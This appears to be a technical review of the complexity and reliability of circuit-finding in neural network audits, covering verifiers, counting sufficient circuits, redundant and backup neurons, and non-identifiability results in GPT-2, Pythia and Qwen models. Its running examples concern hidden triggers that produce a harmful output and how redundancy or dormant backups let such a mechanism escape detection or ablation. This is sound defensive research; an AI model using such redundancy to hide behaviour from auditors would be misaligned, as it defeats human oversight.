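The solver can also test interventions. To stop the harmful output, G and H must both be false. If the auditor allows at most one unit to be removed, at least two of the three variables must be true, and there is no solution. This proves that no single-unit ablation stops the behaviour. A greedy search cannot prove this, because it can miss an intervention that exists.

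In a deeper network, the formula also has to describe how each activation depends on the units that remain in earlier layers. It represents the arithmetic bit by bit, so each weight adds many clauses. A network with 10,000 weights might give a formula with a few million clauses, which is a manageable size for current solvers, but a model with 405 billion weights would give one with trillions. Even some small formulas take solvers a very long time.

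### Finding circuits with a verifier

Hadad and colleagues compare a circuit with the network using a verifier instead of ordinary test runs. They fix the activations of the missing units in a copy of the circuit, then join the copy and the network into one larger network that gives both the same input. The verifier tries to prove that the difference between their outputs stays below a limit for every input in a region.

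A second version of the test keeps the circuit's input fixed and gives the original network a separate input. The units missing from the circuit take their activations from the original network, and the verifier tries to prove that the circuit's output stays nearly the same for every separate input in the region. This checks whether the circuit still works when activations in the rest of the network change.

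The table shows the average results for a greedy search with each test. Each circuit had to work for three sample images and, depending on the test, for small changes to the circuit's input or to the activations of the missing units.

| Task | Units in the network | Units kept, input varies | Time | Units kept, missing units vary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images | 8 filters | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 5.4 | 3 minutes |
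| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 65.6 | 90 minutes |

A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. The network for small photographs has 6,144 activations in its convolutional layers but only 72 filters. Using filters as units therefore shortens the search by a factor of about 85, but the result cannot show which places in the image matter.

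Some of the verified circuits were large. For the photographs, the second test kept 91% of the filters. An auditor could be sure that these circuits worked, but could exclude only a few filters from the explanation.

Some of the extra units may be due to the verifier. Verifiers often calculate an outer limit on the possible outputs instead of the exact range, because this is faster. If the limit is too loose, the verifier cannot confirm that a circuit works without a unit, and the greedy search keeps that unit even if the circuit does not need it, though the final circuit is still correct.

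The greedy search on the photographs made 72 checks in 50 minutes, or about one every 41 seconds. At that rate, searching a network with a million units would take 1.3 years, and in practice much longer, since each check also becomes harder as the network grows. Bisection would need about seven checks for 72 units and 20 for a million. In the experiments on handwritten digits, bisection finished first but produced larger circuits than the greedy search.

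Hadad and colleagues search for blocking sets, which can prove that a circuit is close to the smallest possible. This search slows as networks grow, because the number of candidate sets of up to three units grows as n^3. There are 4,991 candidates for 31 neurons, which computers can check in parallel, but there would be about 1.7 × 10^17 for a million units.

These networks are tiny by current standards. The one for handwritten digits has 10,479 weights and biases, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 39 million times as many.

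## Counting circuits and searching for them

For large networks, auditors mostly rely on heuristics, which are fast search methods that do not guarantee the best answer. A heuristic has to find only one valid circuit, so it might still succeed if the network contains very many. Adolfi and colleagues therefore study how many sufficient circuits a network has. They suggest that knowing whether circuits with a desired property are abundant would help predict whether a heuristic search will find one.

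### The counting queries

A counting query takes the same input as a search query, but its answer is the number of solutions. The auditor can count the sufficient circuits with exactly u units, those with at most u units, or only the minimal ones, with or without a size limit. These counts exclude the whole network because it is always sufficient.

In the earlier network with trigger t and hidden units g, h and r, two sufficient circuits for t = 1 have three units: {t, g, output} and {t, h, output}. Three more have four units, because any two hidden units are enough to produce the harmful output. There are therefore 2 sufficient circuits with at most three units and 5 with at most four. Only the three-unit circuits are minimal, because each four-unit circuit contains one of them.

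Adolfi and colleagues prove that the local counting queries are #P-complete. For queries with a size limit, they reuse the perceptron that has a unit for each person and each friendship. A counting reduction has to preserve the number of solutions, not just the yes-or-no answer. Their reduction does this because each group of k mutual friends corresponds to exactly one sufficient circuit within the size limit. For example, if four people are all friends with each other and k = 3, there are four groups of three. The perceptron has 12 units, and exactly four of its sufficient circuits have eight units or fewer.

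The paper proves only that the global counting queries are #P-hard, although its main text calls them #P-complete. Membership in #P requires a quick way to check each solution, and none is known for global circuits. Membership is also in doubt for minimal circuits in the local case. To confirm that a circuit is minimal, the auditor must rule out the removal of every group of its units, and the membership proof does not explain how to do this quickly. The hardness results do not depend on this step.

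The queries with a size limit are also #W[1]-hard, the counting equivalent of W[1]-hard. This holds even when depth, circuit size and the other quantities that don't make the search feasible are all small. For minimal circuits of any size, Adolfi and colleagues prove only the #P results.

Counting the circuits within a size limit is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero means that one does. Computing an exact count to predict whether a search will succeed is harder than the search itself.

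### Easy to find, hard to count

Finding one complete assignment of workers to jobs is easy, but counting all such assignments is #P-complete. There are n! ways to pair n workers with n jobs, or about 2.4 × 10^18 for n = 20, but a simple method finds a complete assignment without trying them all. Suppose Ann has job 1, and Ben, who has no job yet, can do only job 1. If Ann can also do job 2 and it is free, the manager moves Ann to job 2 and gives job 1 to Ben. In general, the manager looks for a chain of such moves that ends at a free job. Each chain adds one worker to the assignment, so n chains are enough, and finding each takes at most about n^2 steps. In June 2026, five researchers proved that with many processors working in parallel, the time grows only as a polynomial in log n (Aaronson, 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*).

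This method stops at one complete assignment and gives no information about how many others exist. To count them, let a_ij be 1 if worker i can do job j and 0 otherwise. The number of complete assignments is the permanent,

perm(A) = Σ_σ a_1σ(1) × a_2σ(2) × … × a_nσ(n),

where the sum covers all n! ways σ of pairing workers with jobs. Each term is 1 if every worker in the pairing can do the job, and 0 otherwise.

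The determinant has the same formula, except that half of the terms have a minus sign. This makes it much easier to compute. Subtracting one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can simplify the matrix step by step until the determinant is easy to calculate. The same subtraction can change the permanent. If two workers can each do both jobs, every entry is 1 and the permanent is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Subtracting the first row from the second turns the second row into zeros, and the permanent falls to 0.

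Changing one of the four entries to −1 makes the determinant 2, which is the right count. A fast way to choose such signs for every table would make counting easy. According to *valiants permanent contributions* (2011), Valiant's work on the permanent is evidence that no such method exists, even one that can examine the whole table before choosing the signs.

The same contrast appears in neural networks. Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting minimal circuits of any size is hard by starting from the problem of the host who leaves out guests so that no two of the rest are on bad terms. A list of excluded guests is minimal if inviting any one of them back would cause a quarrel. The host can find a minimal list by excluding everyone and then inviting people back one at a time whenever this causes no quarrel, but counting all the minimal lists is #P-complete. The reduction builds a perceptron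 whose minimal sufficient circuits correspond one to one with these lists. In these perceptrons, a single greedy pass finds a minimal circuit, but no polynomial-time method can count all of them unless P = NP.

The November 2026 theorem VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI proved separately, concerns algebraic circuits, which compute a polynomial from variables and constants using only addition and multiplication. These are unrelated to the circuits in an audit. Computational Complexity reports that Anthropic's proof shows that an algebraic circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix needs at least 2^(c (log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c > 0. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, adds that OpenAI's bound has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but far more slowly than the roughly 2^n operations used by the best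 known method for computing the permanent.

The theorem does not show that #P functions are hard for ordinary programs. A program can compare numbers, inspect individual bits and choose its next step based on what it finds, which an algebraic circuit cannot do. It is not known whether every #P function can be computed in polynomial time, although P ≠ NP would imply that some cannot. Aaronson treats the new theorem as slight evidence for P ≠ NP, and raised his estimate of its probability from 95% to 96%.

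### Number and density

Even if an auditor knows that a network has a huge number of valid circuits, the chance of finding one by random search depends on their density, the fraction of subsets of the network's units that are valid circuits. If the density is p, an auditor who tests random subsets needs about 1/p tries on average.

| Possible subsets | Valid circuits | Density | Average number of tries |
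|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 2^10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2^1000 | 2^500 | 1 in 2^500 | 3.3 × 10^150 |
| 2^1000 | 2^990 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 |

The network in the first row has 1,024 valid circuits, and the one in the second row has 3.3 × 10^150. But a machine that tests a billion subsets per second would need about a microsecond to find one in the first network and about 10^134 years in the second.

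Adding irrelevant neurons can increase the number of sufficient circuits without making the search easier. Suppose an auditor adds m neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero. These neurons never affect the output, so a sufficient circuit stays sufficient when any of them are included. If there is no limit on circuit size, this multiplies the number of sufficient circuits by 2^m. It also multiplies the number of subsets by 2^m, so the fraction of subsets that are sufficient stays the same.

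With a size limit, the density can even fall. Consider a network of 1,000 units whose smallest sufficient circuit has 100 units, and suppose the auditor accepts any circuit of at most 110. Adding 1,000 irrelevant neurons to the network creates at least 2.6 × 10^23 new valid circuits, because adding any ten of them to the smallest circuit produces another valid one. But the number of subsets within the limit grows much faster, so the density falls by a factor of more than a billion.

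Searching the larger network is also at least as hard as searching the original one, whatever other method the auditor uses. The auditor can drop the irrelevant neurons from any valid circuit found in the larger network to get a valid circuit in the original, so a fast method for the larger network would also give a fast method for the original.

Counting only minimal circuits excludes irrelevant neurons, but duplicated neurons can still make the count very large. Suppose a behaviour depends on 100 calculations, and each has its own pair of neurons, either of which is enough. There are then 2^100 minimal circuits, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A random subset of the 200 neurons includes at least one from every pair with probability (3/4)^100, or about 3 × 10^−13. If each calculation had a single neuron, the probability would be only 2^−100, so duplication helps, but random search would still take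 about three trillion tries.

Random search works when the density is high and each candidate takes little time to check, as in local queries. Search can also succeed at low density, because many heuristics use the structure of the problem. If only one of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 ways to match 20 workers to 20 jobs is valid, the method of chains still finds it almost immediately. Bisection likewise finds a quasi-minimal circuit quickly, however rare such circuits are.

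Adolfi and colleagues note that trained networks could have structure that helps heuristics, such as redundancy, but that experiments so far suggest general-purpose heuristics do not benefit from it.

### Ten redundant neurons

Redundancy can make a mechanism easier to find and harder to remove. Suppose that ten hidden neurons each copy a trigger t, and that the output unit computes

h_1 + h_2 + … + h_10 − 1

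and produces the harmful output if the result is zero or more. The other neurons in the network have no effect on this output, so the auditor leaves them in place. When t = 1, any one of the ten neurons is enough for the harmful output.

The ten neurons have 1,024 subsets, and all 1,023 non-empty ones are sufficient. Only the ten single-neuron subsets are minimal. An auditor who picks a subset at random has a 99.9% chance of getting a sufficient one but only about a 1% chance of getting a minimal one. A greedy search, however, finds a minimal subset with ten tests, by removing nine neurons and keeping the last.

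The auditor has to ablate all ten neurons to stop the harmful output, because ablating nine or fewer of them has no effect. A random ablation succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average.

These two probabilities add up to 1 because an ablation stops the behaviour exactly when the remaining neurons are not sufficient. The same holds for any network on a given input, as long as removing a neuron means setting its activation to zero. If a fraction p of all subsets are sufficient, a random ablation stops the behaviour with probability 1 − p.

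The number of minimal circuits is a poor guide to how many neurons the auditor must remove. The table shows cases in which the output unit requires more than one of the ten neurons.

| Neurons needed for the harmful output | Sufficient subsets | Minimal subsets | Neurons to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 968 | 120 | 8 |
| 5 | 638 | 252 | 6 |
| 8 | 56 | 45 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

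The auditor must remove ten neurons in the first row, which has 10 minimal subsets, but only three in the fourth row, which has 45, because the subsets in the fourth row overlap more. In the first row, no two minimal subsets share a neuron, so the auditor must remove one neuron for each. In the fourth row, any two share at least six neurons, so removing one neuron breaks many subsets at once. The last column gives the size of the smallest blocking set, as Hadad and colleagues use the term.

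Finding the right ablation is computationally easy in this example. An auditor who suspects these ten neurons can ablate them all and then restore them one at a time. The harmful output returns each time, which proves that all ten must stay ablated. But in practice, an auditor who finds one sufficient neuron, or tests neurons one at a time, has no sign that there are nine more. If the ten neurons also contribute to useful behavior, ablating them all will cause more damage than ablating one.

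### Estimating the number

An auditor can estimate the density of valid circuits by testing random subsets. If 100 of 10,000 subsets are valid, the density is about 1%. If none of 3,000 is valid, the auditor can be 95% confident that the density is below 0.1%. This takes only 3,000 runs on a given input, and the auditor can use the estimate to judge whether random search is likely to work. However, sampling cannot distinguish a network with no valid circuits from one in which 2^500 of the 2^1000 subsets are valid.

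In 1983, Larry Stockmeyer proved that approximate counting is much easier than exact counting appears to be. The method needs an NP oracle, which is a hypothetical device that answers any NP question in a single step. A modern version works as follows:

1. Select each unit of the network with probability 1/2.
2. Flip a coin to decide whether a circuit must contain an even or an odd number of the selected units.
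3. Ask the oracle whether any valid circuit meets this condition.
4. Add more conditions of the same kind until the oracle answers "no".

On average, each condition eliminates half of the remaining circuits. If some circuit satisfies 40 conditions but none satisfies 41, the original number was probably near 2^40. In the example with ten neurons, ten conditions leave about one of the 1,023 sufficient subsets on average.

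With enough repetitions, this method very likely gives an estimate within a fixed factor of the true number. The auditor can make the estimate more precise by counting lists of 100 valid circuits. If the network has N valid circuits, there are N^100 such lists. An estimate of N^100 that is wrong by a factor of 16 gives an estimate of N that is wrong by about 3%.

The method works for local queries, where checking a circuit is quick. For global sufficient circuits, the auditor would need an oracle for problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

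In practice, a SAT solver would have to replace the oracle. Many solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which tries values for the variables and, after each contradiction, adds a clause that prevents the same mistake. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will beat CDCL. Approximate counting is hard even for good solvers because it uses conditions on whether the number of units is even or odd, which are often difficult for CDCL.

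An auditor with a reliable solver could find a valid circuit by asking one question per unit, without counting circuits. They would ask whether a valid circuit exists without the first unit, leave that unit out if the answer is "yes", and move on to the next. The approximate count is more useful for judging how many other circuits the search might have returned.

### Searching for a single solution

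Knowing that there is exactly one solution probably does not make an auditor's search easy in general either. In 1986, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that if a fast method could find the solution to any NP problem that has exactly one, even if it failed on all others, then a randomised method could solve every NP problem quickly. Most complexity theorists consider that almost as unlikely as P = NP.

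The proof uses the same random conditions as approximate counting. If a problem has about 2^40 solutions, adding about 40 conditions leaves exactly one solution with a reasonable probability. The number of solutions is unknown, so the procedure tries every possible number of conditions and repeats this several times. At least one of these attempts very likely leaves exactly one solution, which the assumed method for unique solutions would find.

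This result also applies to circuits. Take a 3-SAT formula with m clauses. For each clause, create seven people, one for each setting of its three variables that makes the clause true. Two people are friends if they belong to different clauses and their settings agree on every variable they share. Each group of m mutual friends corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula. Adolfi and colleagues' reduction turns each of these groups into exactly one small sufficient circuit. A formula with one solution therefore becomes a network with one sufficient circuit within the size limit, and finding that circuit is as hard as solving the formula.

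### What current tools cost and return

Current circuit-finding tools avoid these hard problems by giving weaker answers. At a tenth of a second per test, a greedy pass over the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 405B would take about eight days. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster. It uses gradients to estimate how much patching each connection would change the output, so one set of passes through the model scores every connection.

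In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduce CircuitLasso, which records a model's activations on many inputs and uses regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. A penalty sets most connections to zero, and the remaining ones form the circuit. The method needs neither patching nor gradients through the model.

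They compared three tools on 17 small transformers whose correct circuits were already known. EAP-ig is a more accurate version of EAP that averages gradients over several points. An error is a connection that the tool missed or wrongly included.

| Tool | Average time | Average number of errors | Share of errors that were missed connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 16.3 seconds | 3.16 | 81% |
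| EAP | 33.7 seconds | 3.61 | 72% |
| EAP-ig | 49.1 seconds | 2.98 | 75% |

The differences in accuracy are small. CircuitLasso and EAP-ig scored the same on 11 of the 16 synthetic tasks. The times were measured on a single graphics processor.

In another experiment, the goal was to find learned features that made a classifier rely on gender when predicting a person's profession. On Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds, while an existing method based on interventions took 908 seconds. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting the features.

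These tools do not guarantee a minimum circuit, or even a minimal one. CircuitLasso returns one circuit for a whole task and does not search for the smallest circuit on each input. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that methods which directly optimise a circuit's faithfulness offer guarantees that CircuitLasso lacks.

The example with ten redundant neurons shows how much the answer can depend on the tool. Greedy pruning removes nine neurons and returns the last one. A tool that scores neurons by their contribution to the sum gives all ten the same score, so it may return all of them or an arbitrary selection, depending on its threshold. Regression cannot tell the ten apart because they always have the same activation. Any of these circuits may be enough to reproduce the harmful output, but an auditor who tries to eliminate that output by removing one of these circuits will fail if the circuit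 omits even one of the ten neurons.

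## Several circuits for one behaviour

An auditor who finds a circuit that passes every test may still have missed the one that matters, because other circuits may pass the same tests. In the network with trigger t and hidden units g, h and r, the circuits {t, g, output} and {t, h, output} are the same size and both reproduce the harmful output. More computing power does not help the auditor choose between them, since an exhaustive search would return both.

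Non-identifiability means that several different explanations meet the stated test of validity. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied it to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if the explanations propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

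Identifiability depends on the test. If the auditor asks for an account that predicts the output after every possible ablation of g, h and r, instead of a circuit that works alone, only one rule fits. When t = 1, the harmful output appears exactly when at least one of g and h remains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls such cases overdetermined, meaning that several causes are each enough for the effect, and recommends more targeted interventions. Preferring the smallest circuit does not single one out in this example, because the two circuits are the same size.

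### Similar problems

A search may be unstable, returning different circuits on different runs, because it makes mistakes rather than because several circuits are valid. A stable search can also miss valid circuits. In the example, a greedy search that tries to remove r, g and h in that order always returns {t, h, output}, although {t, g, output} is just as good. More data can make a search more stable, but the network still contains both circuits.

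Backup components act only after an ablation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) cite two earlier findings in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that stay largely inactive until an experimenter ablates the heads that normally do the job. McGrath and colleagues coined the term "hydra effect" for cases where one component takes over from another after an ablation.

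A small network shows why a backup is easy to mistake for a second mechanism. Unit g copies the trigger t. Unit b, in a later layer, computes ReLU(t − g). The network produces the harmful output if g + b − 1 is at least zero. With t = 1, the results are as follows.

| Ablated | g | b | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| g and b | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

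Unit b is inactive in an ordinary run, yet {t, b, output} is a sufficient circuit, because testing it alone removes g, which activates b. The auditor can recognise b as a backup by recording activations in an ordinary run. But if the auditor removes g while holding b at its ordinary value of 0, the harmful output stops, and g looks like the only cause. If g were removed from the real network, b would activate and the harmful output would continue. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the absence of such dormant circuits among the assumptions behind activation patching, and notes that researchers often leave these assumptions unstated.

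Networks with different weights can also compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. This example compares two networks, whereas non-identifiability can arise within one network whose weights are fixed.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example is a perceptron with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, trained to compute XOR.

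They tested two strategies. One finds a circuit and then works out what its units compute. The other starts with an algorithm, written as a combination of logic gates, and looks for units that carry out its steps. Each strategy has two stages, and the explanation was not unique at any of the four stages.

| Question | Candidates | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | All circuits in the network | The circuit gives the right outputs when run alone | 85 circuits |
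| What does a given circuit compute? | Logic gates for each unit | The gates match the units' activations | About 536 readings per circuit |
| Which algorithm does the network use? | Two algorithms | Swapping activations has the effect that the algorithm predicts | Both pass |
| Where are the algorithm's steps? | Groups of units for each step | The same swapping test | 159 placements for the two algorithms |

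The swapping test replaces some units' activations with the ones they have on another input. If those units hold the value of a step in the algorithm, the network's output should match the algorithm's output when that step's value is swapped in the same way. Méloux and colleagues counted only placements that passed for every pair of inputs.

One circuit can have hundreds of readings because a unit's activation is a number, while a logic gate outputs true or false. Suppose a unit has activation 0 when both its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if the auditor treats activations above 0.25 as true, but AND if the threshold is 0.75. The reading must also fit the units in the next layer, but several combinations of readings often do.

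Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of readings grew from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, and the median number of placements grew from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The reading counts are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

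Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number did not change significantly beyond four gates. Units in language models serve many tasks, so results from networks trained on a single gate may overstate the problem for language models.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last four layers, with ten units in total, had 3,209 valid circuits. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

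Some of the counted explanations hardly differ. The circuit test does not require circuits to be minimal, so one valid circuit can contain another. In one XOR network, four algorithms passed the swapping test, but they form two pairs, and the algorithms within each pair differ only in which value is labelled true. For example, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" means the same as "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", and both were mapped to the same units. Other differences are real, such as where a value is held. In the same network, either of two units could hold the value of "A or B", much as g and h can each carry the harmful signal.

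Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should explain why.

### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for several circuits in the pretrained language model GPT-2. They used a standard test in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuits are sets of connections between components, as in most studies of language models. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

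The two reported circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each one alone gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one in every test sentence. The overlap is small, but about twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of these sizes would share. In 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits used 7,382 different connections in total, and only 11 appeared in all 20.

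Low overlap does not mean that the circuits are independent, however. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either some of the 96 missing connections are essential to the second circuit, or other parts of the model interfere with what remains of it.

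They then searched the 11 shared connections for the smallest set that still does the task, and found three that reach 86.7% accuracy alone. These three form a path from the input through one MLP and one attention head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%.

When Chen and colleagues excluded all three connections from the search, they found no accurate circuit for the task as a whole, but they did find accurate circuits after splitting the task into its two word orders. These circuits work in isolation, yet the full model fails without the three connections. As in the earlier example with an inhibiting unit r, an ablation can stop a behaviour while leaving a circuit that could still produce it.

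Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups, because the circuits are active when the model runs normally. Their accuracy figures do not establish this, because they measured accuracy by running each circuit alone, and unit b would pass the same test. Most of their results, including those on the three connections, are for GPT-2 only.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

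Chen and colleagues found different circuits by deliberately searching for them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether differences between circuits correspond to differences in what they do. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a copying task in which the model should continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D.

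They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. For each model and condition, they ran the ACDC pruning tool on three separate sets of examples, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 39% of the connections that appeared in either one, and two from different bands shared 37%. Circuits for low-frequency words were slightly larger in four of the five models, which might suggest that rare words have their own mechanism.

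Further tests contradicted this:

- Circuits from different runs within a band were interchangeable. On another run's test examples, a circuit's accuracy was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own.
- Connections found in only one band's circuits helped almost equally on the others. Adding them to a shared core raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band.
- Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.
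- Activations from one band could replace those from another. In the same four models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers on two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt showing which to use. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to recall an answer memorised in training. In six of these models, ablations showed that the rules used different components. In all six, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21% on average, against 79% for repeated runs on one rule, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

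A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found circuits that differed in structure but worked across bands. Both tasks are simple, all the large models belong to one family, and the circuits treat every position in the prompt alike. The smallest difference the transfer test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it would have missed a hazardous mechanism that acted on one prompt in a thousand.

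Bayat Makou and colleagues separate three possible sources of variation: unstable searches, several valid circuits, and several independent pathways in the model. Their results directly support the first two. They consider the third possible but say that confirming it would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

### All subsets of 12 neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined interventions instead of complete circuits. It follows a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The demonstration did not show whether all 18 neurons were needed, or whether removing other neurons could have had the same effect.

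Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and tested each model on the ones it could answer. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched them with their activations from the question's first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". An answer counts as flipped if the model then ranks the first step's answer (Simba in this example) above the correct one. Twelve neurons have 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

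| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer. Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the correct answer led by less than 4 points on the model's internal score, and for 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-point cut-off after seeing some of the data and treats the pattern as exploratory.

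Disjoint interventions do not prove that a behaviour has several mechanisms. Suppose an output unit computes g + h − 2, and both g and h are 1. The harmful output needs both units, so there is only one sufficient circuit, but removing either unit stops the output. Having several disjoint interventions gives the auditor a choice of ways to remove a behaviour, while having several sufficient circuits makes it harder to remove. Patching complicates this comparison because it can also introduce a new answer. In Yavuz's experiments, patching typically raised the score for "Simba" about as much as it lowered the score for "Scar".

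The results cover at most 11 questions per model and only interventions at the last position in the prompt. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the model's scores for the two answers and did not check what text the model would generate. Neurons outside the selected 12 might also flip the answers.

A separate experiment in the same paper shows that an ablation can mislead even when random neurons are used for comparison. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so there was no evidence that they held information about a particular city.

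### Separate mechanisms or one

If valid circuits can be separate mechanisms, an audit may find a harmless-looking circuit and miss a hazardous one. The earlier network with inputs a, b and c outputs 1 when a = 1 or when b = c = 1. Suppose a is an ordinary request, and b and c together are a secret trigger. On a = b = c = 1, the smallest sufficient circuit is {a, p, output}, which responds to the ordinary request. An auditor who stops there never examines {b, c, q, output}. Removing p would stop the response to a alone, but the trigger would still work.

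*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives some support to this reading. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the same name-completion task, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and their agreement in function was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late layers, so two auditors could easily give contradictory accounts of the same model.

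Part of this disagreement comes from using different tests of validity, and that part is not strictly non-identifiability. The settings included four measures of how well a circuit works and several kinds of ablation. Mahale also turned each circuit into a short standard statement about where the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread. These statements differed in 73% of all pairs and in 59% of pairs that used the same measure. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed for each model and confirmed that most of their circuits retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy, which may explain why their circuits agreed so much better in function.

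The other reading is that the circuits are variants of one mechanism, described in too much detail. If a message can take either of two connections between the same components, two circuits may differ in that connection and still perform the same calculation. The Pythia results fit this account, as does GPT-2's failure after the removal of a single circuit.

Coarser units can restore agreement between circuits, but they make the circuits less informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with those made of individual neurons. The component circuits were consistent across inputs, but circuits for unrelated tasks also looked alike because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied from input to input. If every audit finds the same few MLP blocks, auditors will agree without having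 located the hazard.

Coarser tests can also hide missing parts. In the Pythia study, accuracy was only 12% to 62% when the researchers kept just the connections shared by all five conditions. It rose to between 51% and 99% when they kept every outgoing connection from the same components. An auditor using the coarser test might accept a circuit that lacks much of the mechanism.

Stricter causal tests are more informative, because the two readings predict different results.

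| Test | Separate mechanisms | Variants of one mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Run each circuit on varied inputs | They disagree on some inputs | They agree |
| Swap activations between conditions that gave different circuits | The output often goes wrong | The output follows the inserted activations |
| Remove one whole circuit from the network | The behaviour continues | The behaviour stops |

The first two tests favour a single mechanism in the Pythia models. The third does too, since removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%. But removing hundreds or thousands of connections might stop a behaviour by damaging the model as a whole, so the auditor should also check that the model keeps its unrelated abilities.

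None of these tests rules out a mechanism that acts only on inputs the auditor has not tried. In the example with a, b and c, the two circuits agree when a = b = c = 1 but disagree if a or b changes to 0. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never make that comparison.

### What each reading implies for removal

If the mechanisms are separate, the auditor must disable all of them, as with the ten redundant neurons in the earlier example. Disabling a set of units that includes at least one from each sufficient circuit would do this, but finding a small set is the hard necessary-circuit query. The auditor can make progress by removing one circuit, searching the edited network for another, and repeating until the behaviour stops on all the test inputs. Each search also finds backup circuits that the previous removal activated.

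If the circuits are variants of one mechanism, the connections that appear in most of them are good candidates for ablation. Removing only these may do less damage than removing everything that any search has found. The auditor should ablate them in combination, because single ablations can miss the effect, as they did for the three connections in GPT-2.

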